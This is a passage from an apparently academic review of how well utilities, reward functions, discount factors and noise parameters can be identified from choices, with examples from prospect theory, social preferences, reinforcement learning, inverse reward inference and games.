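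At the first person's values, the Hessian gives a correlation of −0.99 between the estimates of ρ and log β. After 138 choices, 46 of each kind, the standard error of ρ would be about 0.25, compared with 0.03 if the observer knew β.

Glöckner and Pachur (2012) used 138 choices, 66 participants and a much wider range of gambles in their experiment. For a person who is not loss averse and does not distort probabilities, the estimates of ρ and β from those gambles still have a rank correlation of −0.87. No other pair among the four parameters has a correlation above 0.22 in absolute value.

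That experiment also had limited power to detect an individual's departure from expected utility. The median participant had estimates of 0.72 for η and 1.35 for L. If these were one person's true values, the experiment would distinguish them from the closest expected utility model about 46 per cent of the time, at the 5 per cent significance level. Drawing 138 new choices at random from the same set, with repeats allowed, gives a detection rate between 29 and 61 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same person because they used different gambles.

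The problem also affects models other than prospect theory. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) found strong correlations between the parameters of the value function and those of the choice rule in models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups, or links between a parameter and an external measure.

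Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the model treats error, for example by assuming that people err at a constant rate however much is at stake. The noise then doesn't depend on the size of a difference in value, so curvature can't compensate for it. But this estimates real people's curvature better only if they do err that way.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory and one of the hardest to recover. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a recovery test by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers in which the estimates of loss aversion were unreliable and correlated with the curvature of utility for losses. Both parameters affect how bad a loss feels. If loss aversion (L) is 2 and utility is linear (ρ = 1), a loss of £20 has a value of −40. It has the same value if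 L = 3.64 and ρ = 0.8. The values under these two pairs of parameters differ by about 15 per cent for a loss of £10 and 13 per cent for a loss of £40, and differences of that size are easy to miss when choices are noisy.

Researchers often measure loss aversion by asking people to accept or reject a series of bets, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. But a person who turns down an even chance of winning or losing £10 may dislike losses, or may simply tend to say no. According to *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, the parameters for these two tendencies are so highly correlated in recovery tests that neither is recovered well.

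Poor parameter recovery has affected a debate about whether loss aversion is a stable trait. Experimenters had found that people's estimated loss aversion (L) could fall to 1 (no loss aversion) or lower, depending on the range of gains and losses they had seen. André and de Langhe (2020) objected that the estimates came from different sets of bets, and found no significant change when they used only the bets everyone had seen. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles* replies that people still differed greatly in how often they accepted those shared bets, and attributes the missing effect on L to poor recovery. Poor recovery would make both the null result and the original changes in L weak evidence about whether loss aversion changed.

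### People who are easier to measure than others

In a nonlinear model, how well a parameter can be recovered depends on its true value. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, fixed η and β at 0.5 and simulated 300 people who each made the same 200 choices between gambles. A third of them had ρ = 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. The estimates of ρ clustered tightly around the true value when it was 0.8 but scattered widely when it was 0.2.

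Their explanation is that utilities of the form x^ρ spread out quickly as ρ rises, so a small change in a high ρ has a large effect on choices. When ρ is low, all the prizes have similar utilities, and a small change in ρ hardly affects choices. Sloman and colleagues also found that η was easier to estimate when ρ was high, so an experimenter will learn less about how strongly risk-averse people treat probabilities. Choosing the gambles to suit a low ρ improved the estimates for low and middle values of ρ but slightly worsened them at 0.8.

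Sloman and colleagues calculated how fast each choice probability P changes with a parameter to find out where recovery would fail. The square of that slope, divided by P(1 − P), is the Fisher information from one choice about one parameter. Their method therefore detects when choices are insensitive to a parameter, but it can't detect trade-offs between parameters because it varies only one at a time.

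### Dependence that comes from the choices and from the model

Estimates of two parameters can be correlated because of the choices on offer or because of the form of the model, and the remedies differ. In many experiments on generosity, a person divides a fixed sum with a stranger. Each extra pound for the stranger also narrows the gap between them by £2, so the experimenter can't tell whether a generous person wants the stranger to have more or dislikes being ahead. This dependence comes from the choices, and it disappears if the two payoffs vary separately.

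Now suppose that the payoffs, x for the chooser and y for the stranger, do vary separately, but the model is

U = θ₁x + θ₂y − θ₃(x − y).

This equals (θ₁ − θ₃)x + (θ₂ + θ₃)y, so raising θ₁ and θ₃ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 1 leaves the utility of every outcome unchanged. No choice of payoffs can therefore identify all three parameters. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out this null direction in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. They argue that separate weights for being ahead and being behind remove it, but in a linear model they do not. Raising the weight on one's own payoff and the dislike of being ahead by 1, while lowering the weight on the stranger's payoff and the dislike of being behind by 1, still leaves every utility unchanged. The exponents on the payoffs and on the gap in their own model do remove the null direction unless they all equal 1, but utilities still change very little along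 it if the exponents are close to 1.

More often, the model's form allows a dependence between parameters, and the choices determine its strength or even its sign. In an experiment by Kruschke (1993), people learned to sort figures into two categories by the height of a rectangle and the position of a line inside it. A common model of this task has one parameter for how much attention a person pays to position instead of height, and another for how sensitive they are to differences in general.

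When position alone determined the category, the estimates of attention to position and overall sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.58, because a person who attended less to position could still sort the figures in much the same way if they were more sensitive overall. When height alone determined the category, the correlation was +0.61. In two other groups, for whom both features mattered, it was 0.24.

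These differences limit what we can learn from each group's data. Bartlema and colleagues (2014) used the data to divide people into those who attended to position, those who attended to height, and those who responded more or less at random. With the position rule, a test would distinguish a typical person who attended to height from a random responder only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent in the two groups for whom both features mattered. Someone who compared the estimates across groups might mistake a property of the stimuli for a difference between people.

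### Generosity, guilt and trust

Stanley and colleagues studied how much people care about a stranger's payoff. Participants chose between two options, each of which gave one payoff to the participant and one to the stranger. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions and selected one with seven parameters. Four are weights on the participant's payoff, the stranger's payoff, having less than the stranger and having more. The other three are exponents that set how the effects of the participant's payoff, the stranger's payoff and the inequality between them grow with their size.

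They then simulated 73 choosers with 60 choices each, the same numbers as in their experiment, and tried to recover the parameters.

| Parameter | Correlation between true and recovered values |
|---|---|
| Weight on the other's payoff (altruism) | 0.86 |
| Weight on own payoff (self-interest) | 0.83 |
| Dislike of being behind (envy) | 0.71 |
| Exponent on the other's payoff | 0.67 |
| Dislike of being ahead (guilt) | 0.60 |
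| Exponent on own payoff | 0.39 |
| Exponent on inequality | 0.37 |

The narrow range of payoffs is probably one reason the exponents are hard to recover. For payoffs between 1 and 5, an exponent of 0.8 with a weight about 52 per cent larger gives nearly the same utilities as an exponent of 1. The two differ by at most 0.15 of a payoff unit, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices.

Parameters were generally recovered less well in larger models. The average correlation fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. But the best six-parameter model averaged only 0.45, compared with 0.63 for the seven-parameter one, so the number of parameters was not the only factor. In the six-parameter model, the correlation was 0.19 for guilt and 0.05 for the exponent on inequality.

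The correlations may overstate how well the method recovers parameters, for two reasons. First, Stanley and colleagues drew the true values uniformly from the whole permitted range, which for altruism was −1 to 1. Such values have a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for the altruism estimates of the 73 real people, so real people are probably harder to tell apart than the simulated ones. Second, the fitting procedure penalised large weights, because multiplying all the weights by the same number often left the predictions unchanged and the search for a best fit then failed to settle. The penalty pulls the estimates slightly towards zero, and r doesn't measure that bias.

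Group averages were more trustworthy than individual estimates. When Stanley and colleagues simulated new data from the fitted values, they recovered the average dislike of being ahead and the average exponent on the other person's payoff with almost no bias. If the model is right, this supports their finding that people minded being ahead (average weight 0.26) more than being behind (0.02).

Their claim that a third of people put a negative weight on a stranger's payoff is less secure, because it counts the individual estimates that fall below zero. The average weight was only 0.05. If everyone's true weight were 0.05 and all the spread in the estimates were error, 43 per cent of the estimates would still be negative. That is an extreme case, and the recovery test suggests that much of the spread is real, but some of the negative estimates could still be due to error.

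How well a parameter can be recovered can also depend on the model. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* simulated 100 datasets for each of 28 participants. It recovered the moral cost and the softmax noise rather weakly in a model where that cost was fixed, but well in a model where people's valuations could change as they learned what others chose.

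*A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) fits seven parameters to each player's ten decisions in a game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. The parameters include guilt, irritability, risk aversion and the number of steps the player plans ahead. Hula and colleagues call having almost as many parameters as data points an "uncomfortable characteristic" of the model, but report that the parameters are broadly identifiable in data simulated from it.

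This is less surprising than it sounds, because each parameter can take only a few values. Guilt, for instance, is 0, 0.4 or 1. An investor has 28,800 possible combinations of parameters, while five possible investments in each of ten rounds give nearly ten million possible sequences. But some combinations predict similar play. An irritated player behaves as if guilt were zero, so only the timing of ungenerous decisions can show whether a player is irritable or never felt guilty. Simulated players whose true values are among those the model allows are also easier to classify than real people, whose values may fall in between.

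Hula and colleagues used the estimates to compare 55 trustees who had borderline personality disorder with 38 who did not. They classed a trustee as "perilous" if the model assigned them no guilt, or no awareness that the investor might become irritated. They classed 60 per cent of the patients and 29 per cent of the controls as perilous. Random misclassification would usually shrink such a difference, so it is unlikely to have created this one. But a factor missing from the model could have created it, if that factor affected patients and controls differently.

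### Learning from rewards

Parameter recovery has been much better in some models of how people learn from rewards. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* found no significant correlation between estimates of the inverse temperature, β, and the tendency to repeat past choices, which might have traded off against each other. It recovered all the parameters with correlations between 0.75 and 0.98. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* also reported good or excellent recovery of most parameters in several tasks, but only 0.46 for sensitivity to reward in one model.

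*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows how one parameter can make another impossible to estimate. Simulated participants repeatedly chose among four options whose average payoffs drifted over time. A learning rate set how quickly they updated their estimate of an option's value after each payoff. They also had a habit of repeating or avoiding their last choice. A weight w, between 0 and 1, determined how much the learned values counted compared with the habit.

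If w is 0, the learning rate has no effect on behaviour and is a null direction. It can also have no effect on a participant's choices when w is above 0. In Xie's model, a habitual repeater switches only if another option's learned value exceeds the last one's by about 14.8(1 − w)/w points. For w = 0.1 that is 133 points, when the average payoff is about 50. These participants repeated their last choice 92.5 per cent of the time, exactly the rate that the model's random errors would produce if rewards never changed a decision. Participants who avoided their last choice still had to pick among the other three options, so their choices could reflect how they learned.

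Xie fitted the correct model to the first 150 choices of 250 participants at each of seven values of w. Recovery of both w and the learning rate could be poor when w was low. At w = 0.1, the values of w that fitted almost as well as the best one spanned 0.44 on average, nearly half the possible range, compared with 0.08 at w = 0.5.

Participants in this model took the best option 90 per cent of the time, however small its advantage, and otherwise chose at random, rather than following a softmax rule. A small change in a parameter usually leaves the ranking of the options, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The log-likelihood is a series of flat steps, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The Hessian would therefore be no help in judging identifiability, even when the choices contain plenty of information. For between 85 and 97 per cent of participants, several sets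 of parameters tied for the best fit.

Xie also found that predicting behaviour well does not show that a model has captured what drives it. When w was 1, so that only learned values mattered, Xie fine-tuned a large language model on the choices, and it predicted new ones almost as well as the true model. Xie then replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's. The average prediction error (negative log-likelihood per choice) rose by 2.07 for the true model but only 0.19 for the language model. Past choices already reflected past rewards, so the language model could predict well without depending much on the rewards themselves.

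### Steering and reaching

In control tasks, the recorded behaviour is a path through space instead of a list of choices. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2020) presents a method for animals that navigate with uncertain information. It jointly estimates what the animal wants and how it thinks the world works. In tests on simulated agents, the likelihood peaked more sharply around the true parameters with more trajectories.

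This should happen along any direction that is not null. It doesn't show that the method can recover all the parameters from a realistic number of trajectories. A long ridge also becomes narrower as data accumulate, and a plot of the likelihood for two parameters can fail to show a ridge that involves a third.

Berret, Chiovetto, Nori and Pozzo (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked people to reach for a bar and touch it wherever they liked. A combination of two costs, the mechanical work done at the joints and the squared acceleration of the joints, reproduced the average movements best. The weights alone are misleading because the costs have different units. For example, if a reach has a work cost of 5 with a weight of 1 and an acceleration cost of 500 with a weight of 0.01, each term contributes 5 to the total, even though the weight on acceleration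 is a hundred times smaller.

A cost's share of the total, θ_jφ_j / Σ_k θ_kφ_k, is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the units, but it doesn't measure influence on behaviour either. If every comfortable way of reaching the bar took about the same work, work could make up half of the total cost and still have almost no effect on which movement people chose. The Hessian would show this because it depends on how the costs differ between the available movements, not on how large they are.

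### What simulations and Hessians each miss

Recovery tests and Hessians have different limitations. Stanley and colleagues and Xie compared estimated values with true ones, Hula and colleagues counted how often simulated players were assigned to the right values, and Sloman and colleagues measured slopes. The eigenvectors of a Hessian would show which combinations of parameters the data do not determine, but none of these methods does. Perry, Evertz and colleagues looked for such combinations in *Understanding the complexity of computational models through optimization and sloppy parameter analyses* and reduced a large number of parameters to a smaller set, but their model was of reading, not utility.

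The Hessian does not measure bias in small samples. In simulated choices between gambles, the average estimate of ρ was 0.30 for people with ρ = 0.3 and β = 1. When β was 0.2, the average estimate was 0.59, so the noisier people seemed much more willing to take risks than they were. The Hessian at the true values would have shown only a larger standard error for the noisier group.

The Hessian's quadratic approximation can also miss the shape of the errors, which may lie along a curved band. One alternative is to calculate how much worse every other set of parameters in the plausible range would be expected to fit than the true set. This captures the curve without thousands of simulated experiments, but it still requires the model to be correct.

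A researcher can also combine the two methods by first finding the eigenvectors, then running the recovery test on the parameter combinations they define as well as on the original parameters.

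## Beliefs, discounting, noise and error as rival explanations of behaviour

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the observer knew the agent's discount factor, its β, its beliefs about the results of its actions, and the rule it used to turn values into choices. Outside a simulation, the observer has to estimate or guess these things. Statisticians call these unknowns nuisance parameters because the observer must estimate them along with θ, even though only θ is the target. Each one gives the observer another way to explain the same choices.

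### What a nuisance parameter costs

Let η stand for the nuisance parameters (in this section it no longer means the distortion of probabilities). The Fisher information for θ and η together has a block for each, I(θ,θ) and I(η,η), and two blocks that link them, I(θ,η) and I(η,θ). If the observer knew η, the information about θ would be I(θ,θ). If the observer has to estimate η as well, the information left about θ is

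I(θ,θ) − I(θ,η) I(η,η)⁻¹ I(η,θ).

Fisher information is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. Part of the slope in θ can be predicted from the slope in η, and the observer could equally attribute that part to η. Only the remainder carries information about θ, and the formula gives its variance. Because the remainder is a regression residual, it can't vary more than the full slope, so the information left can't exceed I(θ,θ). The subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so subtracting it can't add information in any direction.

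With one parameter of each kind, the formula becomes I(θ,θ)(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two slopes. More data of the same kind doesn't change r, so the fraction of information lost stays at r². In the earlier example with three gambles, not knowing β raised the standard error of the curvature parameter ρ from 0.03 to 0.25, a loss of between 98 and 99 per cent of the information about ρ.

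Rawat and Rust describe an estimator by Aguirregabiria and Mira that first estimates the agent's policy from the data and then uses it to calculate the values of states. In large samples, noise in the estimated policy doesn't affect the estimate of θ, because a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value, just as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes one's height.

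### The scale of the reward against noise

As noted earlier, a softmax agent's behaviour depends on β and θ only through their product. For one-off choices, let g be the features of the chosen options minus the averages φ̄, summed over the record. The slope of the log-likelihood is βg with respect to θ and θ·g with respect to β. In the direction (θ, −β), which raises every weight in proportion to its size and lowers β in the same proportion, the slope is

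β(θ·g) − β(θ·g) = 0

whatever the agent chose, so this is a null direction. Sequential choices have the same one. Doubling every reward and halving β doubles all the action values, which leaves their products with β unchanged.

An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't recover the overall size of θ, but can recover the ratios between the weights. An observer who sees the commuter choose at several tolls could still learn that a minute is worth 20p. The observer couldn't tell whether the commuter cares a lot about time and money but chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and has twice the β. This ambiguity doesn't affect decisions made on behalf of that commuter alone, but it matters to a planner who adds up the utilities of several commuters, because the people with the largest estimated weights may just be the least erratic.

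Researchers usually set the scale by convention, for example by fixing β or one of the weights at 1. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead gives the worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. β then measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility on that scale. But the scale depends on which outcomes the study includes. If someone responded in the same way to a given difference in expected pounds in two studies, one with prizes up to £10 and the other up to £1,000, the estimate of β would be 100 times as large in the second. Helzner therefore compares values of β only within a single design.

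### Beliefs against utilities

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so an observer who knows neither can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of the two. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1 unit, getting soaked lowers it by L, and the person thinks the chance of rain is q. The advantage of carrying the umbrella is qL − 1. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent and would lose 10 units from getting soaked behaves the same way as someone who puts it at 50 per cent and would lose 4. But if a trusted forecaster told both that the chance was 20 per cent, the first would still take the umbrella and the second would leave it at home.

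Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from observed outcomes. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Occasionally the observer can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. The study inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, with some restrictions on the form those beliefs could take.

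Helzner used simulations to test whether choices alone could separate β, beliefs and utilities. Each option had a list of features, which the chooser converted into probabilities of the possible outcomes. The model estimated all three from the choices. It recovered β well. The 90 per cent interval contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, with little bias on average, although the model underestimated the largest values. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were much wider, and the errors in the two sets of estimates were correlated. Many different pairs of beliefs and utilities gave nearly the same expected utilities, and so nearly the same choices.

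A standard check of the intervals did not reveal this problem. It tests, one parameter at a time, whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Beliefs, utilities and β all passed, because an interval can contain the true value 90 per cent of the time and still be too wide to be useful.

One remedy is to add choices between gambles with stated probabilities, because these choices depend on the chooser's utilities but not on their beliefs about the features. Helzner proves that a varied enough set of such gambles identifies the utilities and β together, provided that the chooser is equally sensitive to expected utility in both kinds of choice. In the simulations, however, replacing some of the original choices with choices between these gambles narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1 per cent, so the utilities were still not practically identifiable,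 although they were structurally identifiable.

An observer who knows the utilities and β may still be unable to identify beliefs. With three possible outcomes and five features, the model has ten free belief weights. Each option after the first adds at most one independent comparison of expected utilities, so the observer needs at least 11 different options, and even those may not be enough.

Helzner also applied the method to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model handled insurance claims and chose between bets on urns at several settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The analysis supported an effect of temperature on β in two of the four combinations of model and task, and was inconclusive in the other two. The evidence that the method recovers β accurately comes only from the simulated choosers, because nobody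 knows the true values of β for the language models.

### The discount factor against the reward

If the reward can take any form, a softmax agent's discount factor γ cannot be inferred from its policy. As shown earlier, the reward (1/β) log π reproduces the policy π, and it does not depend on γ. It therefore fits whether the agent is patient or impatient, and whatever the agent believes about where its actions lead.

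In the two-state example, an agent with β = 1 that ignored the future would behave exactly like the softmax agent with γ = 0.9 if it received a reward of 0.69 for switching to B, 1.69 for staying there and 0 otherwise. An observer who did not know the agent's rewards, discount factor or beliefs would have nine unknowns (four rewards, γ, and the agent's belief about where each of four actions leads) but only two numbers from the policy.

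Restrictions on the reward can make γ identifiable. Suppose the observer knows the dynamics and β, and knows that the agent can earn a reward only for staying in B. The unknowns are then that reward, R, and γ. The gap between the action values is 1.69 in B and 0.69 in A, and subtracting the second gap from the first gives R = 1. With R known, only γ = 0.9 produces the gap in A. Rawat and Rust cite a more general result by Abbring and Daljord (2020), who showed that certain restrictions on the reward identify the discount factor if the agent has rational expectations.

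But these estimates can be very imprecise. With 100 recorded choices in each state, the standard error of R would be 0.12 if the observer knew γ and 0.35 if not, so not knowing γ would lose about 87 per cent of the information about R. The standard error of γ would be 0.52, even though γ can only lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 11,000 choices in each state. Rust had the same difficulty with the bus engines.

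*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) studies investors who divide their wealth between a share and a bond and decide how much to spend. An investor's discount rate may change over time, for example to give more weight to the years when their children are at university. The paper gives sufficient conditions for an investor's optimal plan to identify the discounting, the utility of spending and the utility of final wealth. The observer must know the whole plan, which covers more situations than any investor's actual history. For a simpler model with constant discounting, the paper proves that the log-likelihood is concave near the true parameters. This helps a search that starts nearby to find them, but doesn't show how much data a precise estimate would need.

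### When the decision rule is unknown

So far the agent's decision rule has been softmax, with only some of its parameters unknown. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming any decision rule. They call the rule a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

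Suppose someone buys cigarettes every morning. They may enjoy smoking and be good at getting what they want. They may hate smoking and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Or they may buy cigarettes out of habit, regardless of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations like these exist for every policy. In one, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. In another, that reward function is multiplied by −1 and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In a third, the planner follows the observed policy whatever the reward is. This third planner is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

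An assistant that acted on such inferences could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a policy's mistake by how much reward it loses compared with the best policy. Drawing on work by Everitt and colleagues, they note that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can be used to compute it, by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to that description, so they are close to the shortest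 possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the simplest ones that fit the same behaviour. They support this with examples. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

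Simplicity provably cannot separate a reasonable explanation from its opposite. Given any planner and reward that fit the observed behaviour, one can multiply the reward by −1 and use a new planner that reverses the sign again before applying the original one. The policy is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. This result assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as changing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation had the shortest program, but they would have to know the true explanation first.

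In the softmax model, the sign problem is an extreme case of the ambiguity between scale and noise. Changing the signs of both β and θ leaves βθ unchanged, so an agent with β = −1 and weights −θ behaves the same as one with β = 1 and weights θ. Researchers who require β to be positive assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, and the choices provide no evidence for this assumption.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem. Potential shaping depends on where actions lead, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. But someone who pursues R behaves the same way in every environment as someone whose reward is −R and who avoids it. The planner that ignores rewards can also match behaviour in every environment by containing a separate policy for each.

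An observer also can't settle the matter by assigning probabilities to the explanations, because Bayes' rule changes the relative probability of two theories only if they predict different data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, notes that this limit hardly matters when two physical theories make identical predictions, since a physicist can use either. It does matter when an assistant has to work out whether a person wants R or −R, because the two call for opposite actions.

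### Modest assumptions about planning

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let an observer infer the rest from data. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

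Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make only certain kinds of mistake. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. Such an assumption allows impatience as an explanation for a foolish choice, but rules out the possibility that someone always does the opposite of what they want.

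Another way is to use tasks in which the reward is obvious. If a chess player who is trying to win leaves the queen undefended, the observer can attribute the mistake to bad planning rather than a preference for losing the queen. By assuming that the player plans in a similar way elsewhere, the observer can infer preferences that aren't obvious. This also removes the sign problem, because someone who always did the opposite of what they wanted would try to lose at chess. But people may plan differently in different parts of life, and the observer can't use behaviour in those other parts to check the assumption without knowing some of the rewards there.

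Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn the planner and the reward from data in separate steps.

### Small errors in the assumed rule

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct decision rule leads to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions on how an agent's behaviour may depart from each of the standard decision rules before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human irrationality and found that assuming the wrong decision rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the assumed rule becomes more accurate.

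Some mistakes do little harm. An observer who assumes that β is 2 when it is 1 will infer reward differences that are half their true size, but will still rank every policy correctly if the rest of the model is right.

Others distort the reward badly even though they hardly change the predicted behaviour. Suppose a traveller chooses between two roads by softmax with β = 1, but on one day in 20 doesn't pay attention and picks at random. This changes the probability of each choice by at most 2.5 percentage points. When the roads differ in utility by 1, the traveller takes the better one 72 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumes pure softmax infers a difference of 0.94. When they differ by 10, the traveller takes the better one 97.5 per cent of the time, and the observer infers a difference of only 3.7. The observer would wrongly conclude that large advantages matter much less to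 the traveller than they do. The error is large for near-certain choices because the observer infers the utility difference from the log-odds, which change quickly when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

A model with the wrong discount factor can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward. In the two-state example, the shaped reward is 9 for entering B, 0 for staying there and −10 for leaving. Suppose the observer knows the reward for leaving B and knows that staying in A gives 0, but assumes γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9. The inferred rewards for entering B and staying there would then both be too high by 0.46, which is the error in γ (0.05) times the difference in value between the two states (9.24).

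The agent would behave the same way if the potential of B were 1,000 instead of 10, but the same mistake about γ would then make both inferred rewards wrong by about 50. Behaviour doesn't determine the difference between the two states' values, so it doesn't limit the size of the error.

Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the tram wasn't running, a commuter who drove may not dislike trams. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

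### Games between two agents

When several agents interact, an observer also has to consider what each one expects the others to do. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

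In the example, a responder regards any offer below 0.4 of the total as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer of s is worth s − F, where F is how much the responder dislikes being treated unfairly. Rejecting it is worth I, which is what the responder expects to gain in later games by seeming hard to exploit. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I, so no number of observed games can separate F from I.

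| Explanation | F | I | Offer needed if games may repeat | Offer needed in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.15 |
| Mainly reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.05 |

Suppose a new proposer meets the responder in a game that both know they will never repeat. Reputation no longer matters, so only F affects the responder's decision. If the proposer is 90 per cent sure that the responder cares mainly about reputation, an offer just above 0.05 has an expected payoff of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. An offer just above 0.15 is sure to be accepted but yields only about 0.85, so the proposer makes the lower offer. If the responder in fact cares mainly about fairness, they reject it and both get nothing.

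The proposer guessed 90 per cent before seeing any games, and watching a million of them wouldn't have changed that guess. With even odds, the proposer would have made the higher offer and the responder would have accepted. Clifton adds that strategic agents may hide their preferences, for example by refusing low offers to look tougher than they are. The observer may also have to work out what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, which means more explanations fit the behaviour.

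*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for recovering payoffs in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players follow a softmax rule with a known β, and each responds to how often the other chooses each action. The log-odds between two of a player's actions then give the difference between those actions' expected payoffs against the other player's policy. Because the payoffs have the form θ·φ, this gives a linear equation in θ.

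If the players have m and n actions, this gives m + n − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover θ if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of parameters. If each player has three actions, the payoff table has nine entries but there are only four equations, so equilibrium play can determine at most four parameters.

For example, suppose one player hides in the attic or the cellar, and another searches one of them. The seeker wins θ₁ for finding the hider in the attic and θ₂ for finding them in the cellar. If θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 1 and β = 1, the seeker searches the attic about 52 per cent of the time and the hider hides there about 36 per cent of the time. These percentages give two independent equations, which determine both payoffs. But if the payoffs are equal, both players choose each room half the time, whatever the size of the payoffs.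 Both equations then reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, so the observer learns that the payoffs are equal but not how large they are.

Whether the payoffs can be recovered can therefore depend on the payoffs themselves. By contrast, for a single softmax agent with a linear reward and a known β, the null directions are the same for every θ. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded games, but recording more games doesn't shrink the set to a single point.

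Not knowing an opponent's payoffs can matter even if the observer only wants to choose a good strategy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as poachers might respond to park rangers' patrols. If the rangers always patrol in the same way, they learn only what the poachers prefer under those patrols. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some such games, no amount of this data guarantees the leader a nearly optimal policy, because two possible rewards for the follower can predict the same response to the current policy but different responses to other policies the leader might adopt.

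## Watching the agent in several environments, and using the reward in a new one

Some changes to a reward leave the agent's behaviour the same, and which changes do so depends on where the agent's actions lead. An observer who watches the same agent in a second environment may therefore learn something about its reward that could not be learned from the first. For the same reason, a reward learned in one environment can fail in another.

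### A locked door

In the earlier two-state example, the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it stays in B and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward produces the same behaviour but gives 9 for switching from A, −10 for switching from B and 0 for staying in either state. Suppose an observer has recovered the shaped reward, and someone then locks the door from A to B. An agent that tries to switch from A remains there, though it can still leave B.

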